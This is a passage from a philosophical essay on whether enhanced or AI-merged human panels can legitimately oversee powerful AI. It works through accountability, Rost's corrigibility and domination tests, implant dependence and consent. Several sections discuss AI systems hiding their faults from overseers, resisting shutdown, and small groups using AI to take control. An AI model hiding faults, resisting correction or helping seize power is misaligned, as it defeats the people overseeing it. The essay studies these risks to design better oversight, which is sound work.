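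This explains why there can be a line but not why there should be only one. One could draw a smaller circle inside Rawls's, and everyone in it would be equally inside that one too. McMahan's second threshold would be such a circle, containing only the most capable beings. To show that the inner circle does not matter, a defender of equality has to say what equal standing protects and why ordinary people already have it. I think the best answer is that an unenhanced person has a whole life to lose and can ask the panel why it put that life at risk, and that another 45 IQ points would not strengthen anyone's claim to an explanation.

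McMahan points out that some humans have such profound cognitive disabilities that their mental capacities are no higher than those of some animals. A line based on reasoning would exclude these humans, though most people believe they have the same protection against sacrifice as anyone else. One could base equality on belonging to the human species instead. The enhanced would then gain nothing from their intelligence, unless their genes became so different that they counted as a new species. McMahan thinks it would be odd if people needed a biologist to settle a question about moral status.

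Ian Carter offers another reason not to grade people in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011). He argues that respecting someone as a person involves treating them as opaque, which means accepting that they have a basic capacity for agency without measuring how much of it they have. This explains why people can know that abilities differ without letting the differences affect anyone's standing. Choosing the panel's members would require measuring their abilities, but this need not rank their worth as people, just as testing a pilot's eyesight doesn't rank the pilot's worth. Carter's view would forbid using the panel's test scores to decide whose life or freedom matters more.

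Rawls likewise says that unusual impartiality and integrity may make someone well suited to be a judge without affecting equal liberty. In practice, though, it may be difficult to separate holding an office from having a higher rank. Sparrow warns that even debating moral enhancement could revive dangerous ideas about natural inequality, and a panel chosen for superior minds might do the same every time it announced a decision. Its members would also have to apply the principle against their own interests. In the brain disease case, they would have a strong reason to refuse the cure to 10,000 people like themselves, even if some members were patients.

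## Can people hold overseers to account if they cannot follow their reasoning?

Suppose the panel refuses the AI system that would have cured 10,000 enhanced people. Everyone else would want to know whether the members had counted all lives equally or refused for some other reason. The members could publish their analysis, but it might run to thousands of pages that only an enhanced reader could follow. People outside the panel would then struggle to tell a fair decision from a biased one, or an honest mistake from a lie.

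### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing documents is not enough, because it may be nobody's job to examine them. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, but if none are possible, the actor is only providing information.

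The panel could formally meet these conditions by publishing its reasons, appearing before a committee of legislators every month, and losing members for bad work. But each step works only if the legislators can judge what the panel tells them. Legislators who cannot follow the published reasons will not know what to ask. If they cannot tell a good answer from an evasion, they will learn little from the hearing and may dismiss the wrong people or nobody.

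The legislators could ignore the reasons and judge the panel by its results. Raz's theory of authority also relies on people being able to do this. Suppose the panel approves ten systems, estimates a 2% risk of escape for each, and none escapes. There was an 82% chance of this if the estimates were right, but still a 35% chance if the true risk was 10% each time, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the panel was right. Refusals are even harder to assess, since nobody finds out what an unbuilt system would have done. If a system did escape, it might be too late to use the lesson.

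Another option is to require explanations that ordinary people can follow. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that experts under this kind of pressure invent reasons for public use and hide the real ones. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, adds that honest experts may stop acting on any reason they cannot explain to outsiders. For years, Charity Navigator's ratings relied on how little each charity spent on overheads. Donors could easily understand this figure, but charities competing for good ratings cut staff until the charities became less effective. A panel of enhanced overseers under similar pressure might stop rejecting AI systems over dangers too subtle to explain to the public, although finding such dangers is the reason for having the panel. Nguyen still wants transparency where the stakes are high and corruption is likely, because unwatched experts can be selfish and careless.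 Both conditions could apply to the panel, so its members might have to accept public scrutiny and lose some of their advantage.

### Rulers and ruled with comparable minds

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theorists of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. They have never needed to state this assumption, because it has always been true. They expect citizens to follow the reasons for laws, notice when officials abuse their power, and judge how well an authority has served them.

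To test this assumption, Rost imagines an AI that is far more capable than any person or institution and holds a limited public office, such as checking whether countries are keeping a treaty. A constitution restricts it to that job, humans can suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI sincerely tries to do its job, so any failures come from the gap in ability and not from bad intentions. Rost then applies six tests to the arrangement and counts it as inadequate if it fails any of them.

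| Test | Question | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons offered for its power? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it explain itself, answer questions and face sanctions? | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, and depends on technical progress |
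| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can government cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |

Rost counts four of these failures as structural, meaning that they would remain however engineers built the AI, but better design seems able to reduce two of them. The first is that the AI's powers would tend to spread, because legislatures would give it more work if it did its first job well, it would step in during crises, and the boundaries between policy areas are vague. An independent body that ruled on those boundaries could slow the spread. The second is that government would depend on a single machine. Using several AI systems with different goals could let them check one another.

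The failure of legitimacy is harder to fix. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that no human could follow even if all of it were visible. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a program that predicts reoffending, although its developer kept the workings secret. Lawyers could have understood those workings if the developer had disclosed them. But if a superintelligence is useful because it thinks in ways humans cannot, disclosing its reasoning would not help. The failure of non-domination is hard to fix for a similar reason. People usually reform an overbearing institution, but no reform would remove the AI's greater ability, which is the source of its power over them.

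Several safeguards would also fail together. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer legislators' questions, and a government can replace the bank's leaders. With a superintelligence, whatever kept people from understanding its reasons would also keep them from evaluating its answers and contesting its decisions.

One objection is that Rost unfairly guarantees failure by applying democratic tests to a superintelligence, which is by definition beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the tests are not biased towards failure, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests are useful for human institutions, but not that a superintelligence could ever have passed them. The panel might pass them, because its members would still be human.

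### Six tests for fifty people

Rost does not discuss enhanced humans, so applying the tests to the panel extends the argument to a new case.

The test of legitimacy draws on public reason, which Estlund also relied on. In John Rawls's version, reasonable citizens must be able to accept the essentials of the constitution and the reasons officials give for using their power. Citizens do not have to follow every technical step, because Rawls lets officials rely on uncontroversial scientific conclusions. The panel's conclusions could count as uncontroversial only if people outside the panel could dispute them.

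Many people might be able to follow an enhanced panel's reasoning. Rost points out that a diligent reader can in principle follow a judge's 200-page opinion, because the judge and the reader have the same kind of mind. Panel members would speak the same languages as everyone else and have the same needs for food, sleep and company. Millions of unenhanced people already score as high as an average person would after gaining 45 IQ points. The panel would be more intelligent than everyone else only if its members were recruited from the most intelligent people alive. Even then, following an argument is usually easier than discovering it, which is why ordinary physics students can learn relativity. People could therefore follow the panel's reasoning when it presented an argument, but they would find this harder when its members relied on hunches they could not explain.

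Humans are also easier to hold to account, because a government can dismiss or prosecute them. An investigator can find a bribe in an overseer's bank account without understanding AI safety. But prosecution would not deal with overseers who were honestly biased, and the threat of dismissal would be weak if nobody else could do the job.

The panel would be much more corrigible than a superintelligence. An AI might prevent people from switching it off, but 50 people with no army could not stop a legislature from abolishing their office. Legislators would not need special intelligence to vote for this, but they would need the will. The Roman dictator Cincinnatus gave up emergency power after sixteen days, but modern governments have often kept theirs long after the emergency. Members of the panel might be very good at persuading legislators that it was too soon to abolish it.

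A panel of enhanced overseers would find it almost as difficult as an AI does to practice subsidiarity, which means leaving decisions to the most local body that can make them well. If the panel prevented a disaster, legislators might ask it to supervise biology laboratories next, and then the electricity grid. Each request could be sensible, but together they might leave elected governments with little to decide.

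A panel is more resilient than a single machine. Its members can disagree, resign in protest or talk to journalists, and they will not all fall ill at once. However, the same enhancement procedure could leave all of them with the same blind spot. Other regulators might also lose their skills if they left the difficult work to the panel for 20 years.

### The kind master

The remaining test concerns domination, which means being subject to someone's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares a free choice to a set of open doors. If a doorkeeper can shut any of the doors on a whim, a person can walk through one only because the doorkeeper allows it. For the same reason, Roman republicans thought a slave with a kindly master was still unfree. Pettit extends the point to workers whose employer can dismiss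 them at will. A good employer may never do so, but the workers still depend on that employer's goodwill.

A panel with an irrevocable veto could block AI systems that other people wanted. Even if it approved every system that patients hoped for, they would still depend on its goodwill. Companies and charities might avoid criticising the panel's members in case they later needed a favour from them. The arrangement would then fail Pettit's eyeball test, under which free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference caused by unequal power.

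Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses this argument against a superintelligence that cares about people. He says people would be like the pets of a kind owner. He argues that they would not be free even if the superintelligence listened to them and acted in their interests, because freedom requires that people can contest power and, as a last resort, overthrow whoever holds it.

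Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that some domination may be worth accepting. Luck imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to attack every civilisation that might threaten it. A friendly AI that could stop the attack would dominate humanity, but the outcome would be better than if the AI had to obey. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them from doing terrible wrongs. Parents have a similar power over children, although Luck admits children are vulnerable in ways adults are not.

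This is a good argument for giving someone the power to prevent a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the power should be irrevocable. A lifeguard may drag a struggling swimmer out of the sea, and the town can still dismiss the lifeguard. An irrevocable veto would help only if the public was likely to remove the panel when it was most needed, for instance because a company had promised a miraculous cure. That could happen, but requiring a delay before any dismissal would reduce the danger without making the panel permanent. Luck's argument also depends on the dominant agent interfering only for the right reasons, and people who couldn't follow the panel's reasoning would find that hard to confirm.

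Pettit's remedy is for citizens to share control of the government equally. They need laws that limit officials' powers, ways to challenge decisions in the courts, the media and the streets, and a say in how officials are chosen. His "tough-luck test" for whether this works is that people who lose out from a decision should have reason to think they were unlucky, not that someone hostile or indifferent to them was in charge. Suppose the panel blocks a system that might have saved a patient. If an elected legislature had set the maximum acceptable risk at 1%, and the panel estimated the system's risk at 2%, the patient lost under a rule everyone had an equal say in making. If the panel chose the limit itself, the patient would have no such assurance.

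Unlike a superintelligence, the panel's members would get their power from their office and not directly from their ability. They could stop a company only if officials and police enforced their decisions, so the public could end the domination by changing the law. A panel that advises or holds a veto therefore doesn't seem to require a new theory of freedom. A panel that commands is different, because if AI systems ran the police and the army and obeyed only the 50 members, the public could not enforce a vote to dismiss them.

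### Why people put up with central bankers and judges

Most citizens already live under authorities whose reasoning they cannot follow. Few could check a central bank's economic models or a constitutional court's reading of its earlier cases. Pettit thinks governments should usually appoint such specialists instead of holding elections, because the public interest in a narrow field should be fairly clear and elections would tempt the specialists to please their supporters. On this view, a government could appoint a panel to estimate risks, but not to decide how much risk a new medicine is worth, since the public interest there is far from clear.

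Citizens tolerate these authorities partly because their mandates are narrow. A central bank sets interest rates but does not decide who gets a pension, and a court must wait for someone to bring a case. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, says that courts may legitimately strike down laws if they reliably strike down those that clearly violate citizens' equal standing and uphold the rest. He is not sure that American courts meet this standard. Unenhanced judges could enforce some limits on the panel, such as a rule that it may refuse systems but not order anyone to build them. A rule that it may refuse systems only for safety reasons would be harder to enforce, because clever members could probably find a safety argument against almost any system.

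Central banks also publish minutes of their meetings, and courts publish their judgments, often with the arguments of judges who disagreed. Most citizens never read them, but economists and lawyers do. The panel could publish its reasons too, but if only enhanced people could follow them, the public would gain little unless enhanced people outside the panel read them.

Rival experts therefore matter most. Economists in universities, businesses and newspapers criticise central banks, and most of them don't depend on the bank for their jobs. If the panel's 50 members were the only enhanced people, nobody could criticise the panel in this way. If several thousand others worked for different companies, universities and governments, some of them would have good reasons to expose the panel's mistakes. An ordinary citizen might not understand the dispute but could see that there was one. Rivals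 would be better at exposing mistakes about AI than decisions that favoured enhanced people as a group, since they would benefit from those decisions too.

Legislators can replace a central bank's governor or change its mandate, and countries can amend their constitutions to overrule a court. The public could have the same legal power over the panel, but it would be harder to know when to use it. Shoppers notice if a central bank lets prices double, but there might be no such warning if the panel underestimated the risk of every system. Testing the members with planted faults would give the public a score it could understand. But it may take someone as capable as the overseer to tell whether a test measures the right thing, a problem Rost raises that applies here too. Faults that ordinary engineers can plant may be unlike the ones a dangerous AI would hide.

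### Being able to see that one counts

Some defenders of the panel might reject public reason altogether. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) rejects it at least as a rule that citizens may argue only from reasons they share. The rule's defenders think it is oppressive for people to live under principles they reject. He replies that it can be just as oppressive for people to live in a society that ignores the principles they believe in. But his own theory creates a different difficulty for the panel, because it requires a society to treat its members as equals in a way that they can see.

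This requirement follows from how people disagree. Everyone's experience is limited, and people easily mistake what suits them for what is fair, so they will disagree about which laws are fair. They cannot confirm that they are being treated equally by inspecting each law, but they can see whether they have an equal say in making the laws. Christiano adds that they can see whether everyone has the same basic liberties and a minimum income.

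Suppose the panel approves a system that will cure a disease of enhanced people but refuses one that would cure a similar disease in everyone else, because the second system is more dangerous. The decision might be fair, but the unenhanced patients could see only that people like the panel's members got a cure and they did not.

The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that people would be publicly equal under an autocrat who reliably produced just results. A defender of the panel could say the same about it. Christiano replies that people who have no say, and who know how biased human judgement is, would have good reason to conclude that their interests were getting less weight. He argues similarly against giving extra votes to the most competent citizens, since people disagree along partisan lines about what counts as competence.

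That second argument is weaker for technical work, because counting how many planted faults someone has found is not partisan. Christiano also allows experts a role, provided citizens choose society's aims and experts only look for ways to achieve them. The panel would again estimate risks, and the public would decide how much risk to accept.

Christiano used to think it was enough for experts to actually pursue the citizens' aims. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable confidence that this is happening. They can get it without becoming experts if experts compete, face sanctions and have overlapping knowledge, so that someone raises the alarm when a political party relies on bad science. With similar overlap, slightly less enhanced scientists could check the panel's work, the most able unenhanced scientists could check theirs, and legislators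 could consult the unenhanced scientists. This would fail if the panel were far more able than everyone else. Overseers might therefore be easier to supervise in a society with people at many levels of enhancement than in one with 50 geniuses and nobody between them and the unenhanced.

*Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* quotes the political theorist Cristina Lafont, who objects that many important political disputes do not divide neatly into aims and means. Suppose the public set a risk limit of 1%, and the panel concluded that the only way to stay below it was to inspect every home computer. The inspections would be a means to the public's chosen aim, but people would reasonably want to decide whether to allow them, even if they could not check the panel's calculations.

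## If an overseer merges with AI, is a human still in charge?

The panel did better on Rost's tests than a superintelligence mainly because its members are human. People can question them, dismiss them and send them to prison. That remains true of someone enhanced by genes or drugs. It is less clear for someone who has merged with AI, as Musk and Altman recommend, because part of that person's thinking would happen in a machine.

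Pugnet (2026), in *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces, argues that people cannot go on steering AI through keyboards and screens. Pugnet contrasts "alignment-by-control", which constrains the machine from outside, with "alignment-by-integration", which connects human values and intentions to it directly, and expects control to work for a few years but only integration to last. But oversight is a form of control from outside, so if integration replaced control, it is unclear who would oversee the AI. The title is a term from physics and electronics for a circuit that follows a master signal, so anyone who applies it to humans and AI has to explain which of them is the master.

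### Tools, implants and joint minds

People use "merging" to describe several arrangements. Suppose a panel member must decide whether a company's new system is safe, and an AI has already concluded that it is.

In the loosest arrangement, the AI is a tool and the member reads its report on a screen. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, call this intellectual augmentation, a broad term for anything that improves people's decisions or mental performance. It need not change how their minds work. A calculator, for example, gives people the right answer without making them better at arithmetic. If the member works through the report's reasons, she forms the judgement herself. She can find errors by checking a step or asking a colleague, and, like a minister who relies on an adviser, she is responsible for the decision.

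This is no longer true if she stops checking. Erler and Müller accept that people may delegate decisions they don't care to make, such as how to invest their savings. They are more troubled by someone who always defers to an AI on serious ethical questions and can defend a choice only by repeating the AI's explanation. An overseer who did this would fail at the one job the panel appointed her to do. Erler and Müller prefer a proposed "Socratic" adviser, which would prompt users to improve their own reasoning instead of giving them answers. A panel could use AI this way by asking it only for objections to what a member already thinks.

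If an overseer has an implant linked to an AI, much depends on whether the implant only reads signals from her brain or also stimulates it. The Neuralink implant that lets Noland Arbaugh move a cursor reads signals from his brain. Devices that do both were still in development when Erler and Müller wrote. If such a device could carry an AI's conclusions, the overseer might experience them as her own hunches. The judgement would form in her brain, but she would not know how much of it came from the AI, so she would not know what to check. Her colleagues might find an error by asking her to judge the case again with the device switched off.

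It would also be less clear who is responsible. Erler and Müller ask whether a person is fully responsible for a harmful command that an implant picked up from an automatic thought. A two-way link makes the question harder, because the thought might have started in the machine.

In the closest form of merger, which nobody has built, the person and the AI would exchange signals constantly, and neither could reach or reject a conclusion without the other. Every judgement would be joint, including any doubts the person had, so only an outsider could reliably detect an error. A court could still hold her responsible for having merged, as it holds drunk drivers responsible for having drunk, but that would not explain why the pair had approved a dangerous system. Legislators can separately question two commissioners who sign a decision, but they could not separately question the person and the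 AI. If she could step back, consider the pair's conclusion by herself and refuse it, a human would be in charge, but she would not have fully merged.

### Checking a system from the inside

Some philosophers think that a tool can become part of its user's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers give the example of Otto, a man with a poor memory who relies on a notebook to find his way around. They argue that the notebook does for him what other people's brains do for them. As Erler and Müller summarize Clark's conditions, the tool must be reliably available and easy to consult, and the user must accept what it provides more or less automatically.

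The last condition is a serious problem for an overseer, because the more fully an AI becomes part of her mind in this sense, the less she checks it. If it is also the AI she is supposed to review, the system is in effect reviewing itself and her approval is only a formality.

Suppose an honest AI system misses 20% of its own faults when it checks itself, and an overseer judging independently also misses 20%. A dishonest system reports none of its faults. The table gives the share of faults that the system doesn't report and the overseer doesn't catch.

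| How often the overseer simply adopts the system's conclusion | Honest system | System hiding its faults |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4% | 20% |
| Half the time | 12% | 60% |
| Always | 20% | 100% |

An overseer who always adopts the system's conclusion adds nothing, so she can't protect people from a system that hides its faults, which is the kind they most need protection from. Merging might also make her better at finding faults, as its advocates could argue, but deferring to the system too often would outweigh that benefit. Suppose she missed a fifth of hidden faults before merging, and afterward caught every one when she judged for herself. She would still miss more than before if she adopted the system's conclusion in more than a fifth of cases.

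The circularity begins even earlier, because someone has to approve the AI that goes into the overseer's head. The case for enhanced overseers is that ordinary people cannot tell whether a very capable AI is safe. So they would have to either choose an AI simple enough to judge, which might not help the overseer much, or trust one they could not judge. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow finds a similar "bootstrapping" problem in proposals to make people more moral with drugs. If people cannot be trusted with the technology they already have, it is hard to see why they would use these drugs well.

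Approval could proceed in small steps. Unenhanced engineers would approve a simple AI, the overseers who used it would approve a slightly more capable one, and so on. Each step might be reasonable, but a fault missed early could help hide later ones, and after enough steps nobody outside the process could check it.

### Keeping the check independent

The best reply to the circularity problem is that an overseer doesn't have to think with the AI system she reviews. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview of how AI could help small groups take control, suggests building AI systems with different allegiances so that they check each other. A panel could similarly give its members AI systems from several companies and bar each member from reviewing any system made by the company that made her own. Even a member who always adopted her own AI's conclusion would catch 80% of the faults the reviewed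 system was hiding if her AI missed 20% of them.

That figure assumes the two systems fail independently. But AI companies train their systems on much of the same text with similar methods, so the systems may miss the same things. If all 50 members used one AI, they would also share its mistakes, like the judges who had trained together. Some members should probably work without any AI, so that the others can compare conclusions with them.

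Another way to preserve independence is a read-only link, which would carry signals out of the brain but not into it. The member could instruct an AI as fast as she could think, but she would still read its answers on a screen, where she could reread a suspicious sentence or show it to a colleague. This would keep her judgement separate, but it would not provide much of what advocates of merging want, because she would read and understand no faster than before.

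A read-only link would stop the AI from putting thoughts into the member's head, but it would still expose her thoughts to the AI. If the AI could detect which parts of a safety argument made her suspicious, it could rewrite those parts. The link would therefore have to go to a separate system whose records the company under review could not access. Erler and Müller discuss mental privacy as a protection for the user, but an overseer's mental privacy would also protect everyone else.

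These precautions could work for an overseer who uses AI as a tool, and perhaps for one with an implant. They cannot work for the joint system, because any separation that kept the person's judgement independent would undo the merger.

### Inside the head or outside it

Some philosophers think it makes no moral difference whether an aid to thinking is inside or outside the brain. Neil Levy's parity principle holds that changing someone's brain and changing the external tools they think with are ethically equivalent, other things being equal. Danaher disagrees in *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*. He writes about attempts to make people behave more morally, not about overseeing AI, but his argument bears on which kind of enhancement an overseer should have.

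Danaher points out that memories in the brain change as people use them and affect what people notice and want, which is much less true of notes on a phone. Critics of Levy take this as a reason to leave the brain alone, but Danaher thinks it could make improving the brain more valuable. A drug or implant that made legislators more impartial would change how they saw an issue, so they could understand their decision and explain it to others. A bracelet that gave them an electric shock whenever they were about to vote the wrong way might produce better laws without giving them that understanding.

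Danaher thinks understanding is part of what makes political decisions legitimate, along with good results. Most outside aids are now algorithms that recommend an action without giving reasons their users can follow. People who rely on them grow complacent, stop exercising their own judgement and gradually lose the ability to do without them. Danaher would prefer an internal enhancement to outside automation even if it worked without the person being aware of it, because the human would still be a necessary part of the process.

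The usual objection is that outside aids are safer. Nicholas Agar compares the choice to that of a pharaoh building a pyramid, who can either strengthen his workers' bodies or buy them better machinery. The machinery is the obvious choice because it does not have to fit into a delicate body. Danaher agrees that changing the brain is riskier, but replies that outside aids have a political drawback that the pharaoh can ignore.

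If Danaher is right, a panel member who reasons better herself is preferable to one who follows an AI's recommendations. An implant that strengthened her own memory would be an internal enhancement in his sense, but one that delivered verdicts from an external AI would have the faults he finds in apps, despite being inside her skull. She would not know the reasons for the verdicts, she would come to depend on them, and humans would play a smaller part in the process. Such an implant could be worse than an app, because she could not put it away as she can a phone.

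Danaher also requires that control over the enhancement stay close to the person, for example through a switch they can flip. This condition would be hard for most AI-linked implants to meet. He introduces it in response to Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson's God Machine, an imaginary computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to commit murder. The machine acts directly on people's brains, but Danaher rejects it because the control is distant and centralised. His argument therefore supports raising an overseer's own abilities more than it supports merging with AI.

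Danaher presents his conclusion as a bet on how technology will develop, and that bet now looks less safe. Current methods of improving healthy adults' brains have small effects, while AI systems have become far more capable. Because he also counts good results towards legitimacy, he would have to weigh the loss of understanding against the disasters that an overseer might be able to prevent only with a machine's help.

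### Who controls the overseer?

A merged overseer would also have to worry about the people who made her device. Sparrow argues that moral enhancement threatens freedom mainly in a political way, because it gives the enhancers power over the people they enhance. A teacher, he says, must be ready to give reasons, and the pupil may reply with better ones, whereas someone who alters a pupil's brain treats the pupil as an object, even if the effect on the brain is the same. On his view, the God Machine dominates even the people it never interferes with, because it could be set to control their motives at any time.

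Sparrow makes an exception for people who enhance themselves. At worst, he says, an earlier self tyrannises a later one, and people generally have a right to do that to themselves. In Greek myth, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Sparrow remarks that he could instead have drunk so much wine that he couldn't reach the helm.

Panel members who chose their implants don't clearly fall under this exception because, unlike wine, an implant leaves its user dependent on the supplier. Someone has to repair the device, update its software, keep out hackers and run the computers at the other end of the link. An update could make the AI slightly less likely to flag a certain kind of danger without the member or her colleagues noticing. A maker could also delay a repair or end the service. When the American company Second Sight ran into financial trouble,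 it stopped supporting its retinal implants, leaving blind patients with devices in their eyes that nobody would repair or upgrade.

An overseer who owed her job and much of her ability to a device would have good reason not to anger its maker, even if the maker never threatened her. Citizens would then be subject to a panel that was itself subject to a company nobody had chosen to govern AI.

The company behind an overseer's implant might be one that the panel was supposed to regulate. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, and Musk founded both Neuralink and an AI company. None of them has proposed using implants for oversight. But if panel members with a Merge Labs device reviewed OpenAI's systems, they would rely on a company that OpenAI partly owned to maintain their implants. Erler and Müller warn that companies may design AI advisers to steer users towards choices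 that suit the company or its business partners. An overseer could easily mistake this steering for her own opinion.

Danaher's condition suggests designing the device to run without the maker's computers and letting the member decide when to install updates. But a member who put off updates would be easier to hack. Erler and Müller write that attackers might steal brain data, take over a machine that the implant controls, or change the signals that a two-way device sends into the brain. An independent body could inspect the updates first, but its experts would need to understand the device about as well as its makers do.

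### Merged people who want power

An overseer whom nobody else controlled could be dangerous in another way. *Cyborg Takeover* (Soundar and alkjash, 2026), a self-described piece of "paranoid speculation", argues that people closely joined to AI will probably reach dangerous levels of ability before AI does alone. Its main example is Levent Alpöge, who announced a solution to the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 after working with Anthropic's model Claude. He apparently did this in his spare time and still finished before OpenAI, which has a professional mathematics team and a model that mathematicians generally consider stronger. This suggests that the right person can add a great deal to an AI, but a gifted person using an ordinary tool could explain the result, so it isn't evidence for implants.

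Soundar and alkjash add that safeguards designed for AI alone are not enough for such pairs, which could keep getting stronger during a pause in AI research as more people joined and the connections improved. That would weaken the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, since a person who had learned to get more out of an existing system would be much harder to find than a data centre. *Cyborg periods* is more optimistic, suggesting that human-AI teams will have more influence over the future than humans alone, and that this could be good if they use it for things like coordination and alignment.

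A small group might be able to seize power, because loyal AI agents could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers now need. *Extreme power concentration* recommends requiring several parties to authorise important actions, building AI systems that follow the law and not just their operator, and using audits to reveal any seizure of power.

All of these safeguards would be useful against an ambitious panel, but merging would weaken some of them. Two signatures give little protection if both signatories are linked to the same AI. A merged overseer would also be harder to dismiss than an ordinary official. A government can cancel an official's passwords within hours, but if the AI ran on a chip inside the overseer's head, removing it might require surgery.

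### What the law means by a human

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, so that "natural persons" (humans, as opposed to companies) can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, stop it with a button or something similar, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

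Article 14 would not apply to the panel's main decisions, because it covers systems in use, not decisions about whether a company may train a new one. But it is a good guide to what lawmakers think a human overseer should be able to do. A merged person would still be a natural person, even with implants, so the wording does not exclude her. Whether she could do what the article describes would depend on how closely she had merged with the AI. A member who used AI as a tool could meet every requirement. A member with a two-way implant could meet them only if she could tell the machine's output from her own thoughts and switch the device off. A member who was half of a joint system could not disregard the system's output, because her own opinion would be part of it.

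The article also has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. If both were linked to the same AI, they would technically comply with this rule but defeat its purpose.

Politicians have used broader language. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *Burnham* (Self, 2026), a news report on his appearance before a parliamentary committee, quotes his warning that AI could soon improve itself "without human direction". He also read out part of a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, in which the institute described companies using AI to build their next models and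 called it highly uncertain whether AI could eventually do this "without any human involvement" (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

Merging makes the differences between human involvement, direction and control important. Any merged person would count as human involvement, because a human brain would be taking part. Direction is a stricter standard, but Musk's idea of humans as a "source of will" might meet it. Burnham's word was control, which requires that a human can refuse what the AI recommends, for her own reasons, and have that refusal take effect. A joint system would fail that standard even if its human half were content. It is also doubtful that "humans" would retain control if only a few merged people had it.

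To find out whether a merged overseer was in control, a government could disconnect her from the AI for a week, give her the records of an earlier decision, and ask her to defend it. She would have to explain why she had approved the system and what evidence would have made her refuse. She would not have to repeat the analysis unaided, since a surgeon can be in charge of an operation that she could not perform without a microscope.

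## Can a person consent to being enhanced for this role?

A government could disconnect a merged overseer from her AI for a week only if the connection was easy to undo. A change to her genes, or an implant that had grown into her brain, would stay with her for life, even after she left the panel. Judges and central bankers don't have to accept anything like this to do their jobs, so it matters whether the panel's members agreed to it. An adult can make that choice, which is impossible for someone whose genes are changed as an embryo.

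Suppose a government asks a healthy engineer to join the panel. She would receive an implant that should greatly improve her reasoning. Nobody knows how it would affect her personality, and surgeons could not safely remove it after the first few months. Officials tell her that humanity needs her.

### What the volunteer knows

In 1947, judges at the trial of Nazi doctors in Nuremberg set out rules for experiments on people. The first rule is that voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". *Can a Soldier Say No to an Enhancing Intervention?* (Latheef and Henschke, 2020) explains this to mean that the person must know enough to understand the decision, be free from force, deceit and pressure, and be able to refuse or withdraw.

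The surgeon could warn the engineer about infections, strokes and seizures, which are known risks of brain implants. Changes in mood, personality or sense of identity are much harder to describe. Saver and Saver (2026), in *Neural Implants*, note that these vary unpredictably and that people disagree about how serious they are. Brain stimulation may leave one patient feeling back in control of her life and another feeling that she has lost control. Experience is also limited. By 2026, fewer than 200 people had received a permanent brain-computer interface to restore control of movement, and the engineer's implant would do something far more ambitious.

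People can consent to the unknown if they understand that it is unknown. The first person to receive a human heart transplant, in 1967, could not have known what would happen to him. But he was dying and had little to lose, whereas the engineer is giving up a life that is already going well.

She might also fail to take in what the surgeon does tell her. Saver and Saver describe a study of people with neural implants. Days or weeks after the consent discussions, about a third could not remember any mention of what would happen to their device when the trial ended. Researchers who found similar gaps in other trials suspected that participants were focused on relieving their symptoms and paid little attention to what came later. Someone who hopes to prevent a catastrophe could easily do the same. The surgeon should explain the risks several times, over months, and check what she remembers.

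One could also enhance her in stages and ask for her consent before each one. But after the first stage, the person consenting would already have changed. Suppose the first stage makes her lose interest in her old friends and she is glad of it. *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?* examines cases like this, where someone approves of her new self after a change to her brain. Her approval might be sincere and well reasoned, or the enhancement might simply have produced it. To help tell the difference, she could write down before the operation which changes she would consider a loss, and ask people who know her well to watch for them.

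Latheef and Henschke argue that a soldier does not owe it to his future self to be enhanced, even if that self would think much better. He remains the same person after the enhancement, so refusing it deprives nobody else. They add that current methods do not improve anyone enough to give the later self authority over the earlier one. A recruiter who told a prospective overseer that she owed the operation to her future self would face both objections. The second would weaken if enhancement became as powerful as its advocates hope, but the first would still hold.

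### "Humanity needs you"

The armed forces have the most experience of asking healthy people to accept medical interventions for the sake of others. Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes that soldiers are likely to feel coerced by the chain of command even when nobody is coercing them. Refusing can damage a soldier's career and leave comrades with extra work. The pressure is greater on indispensable specialists, such as bomb-disposal experts, and if only a few hundred people in the world were suited to the panel, each of them would face the same pressure.

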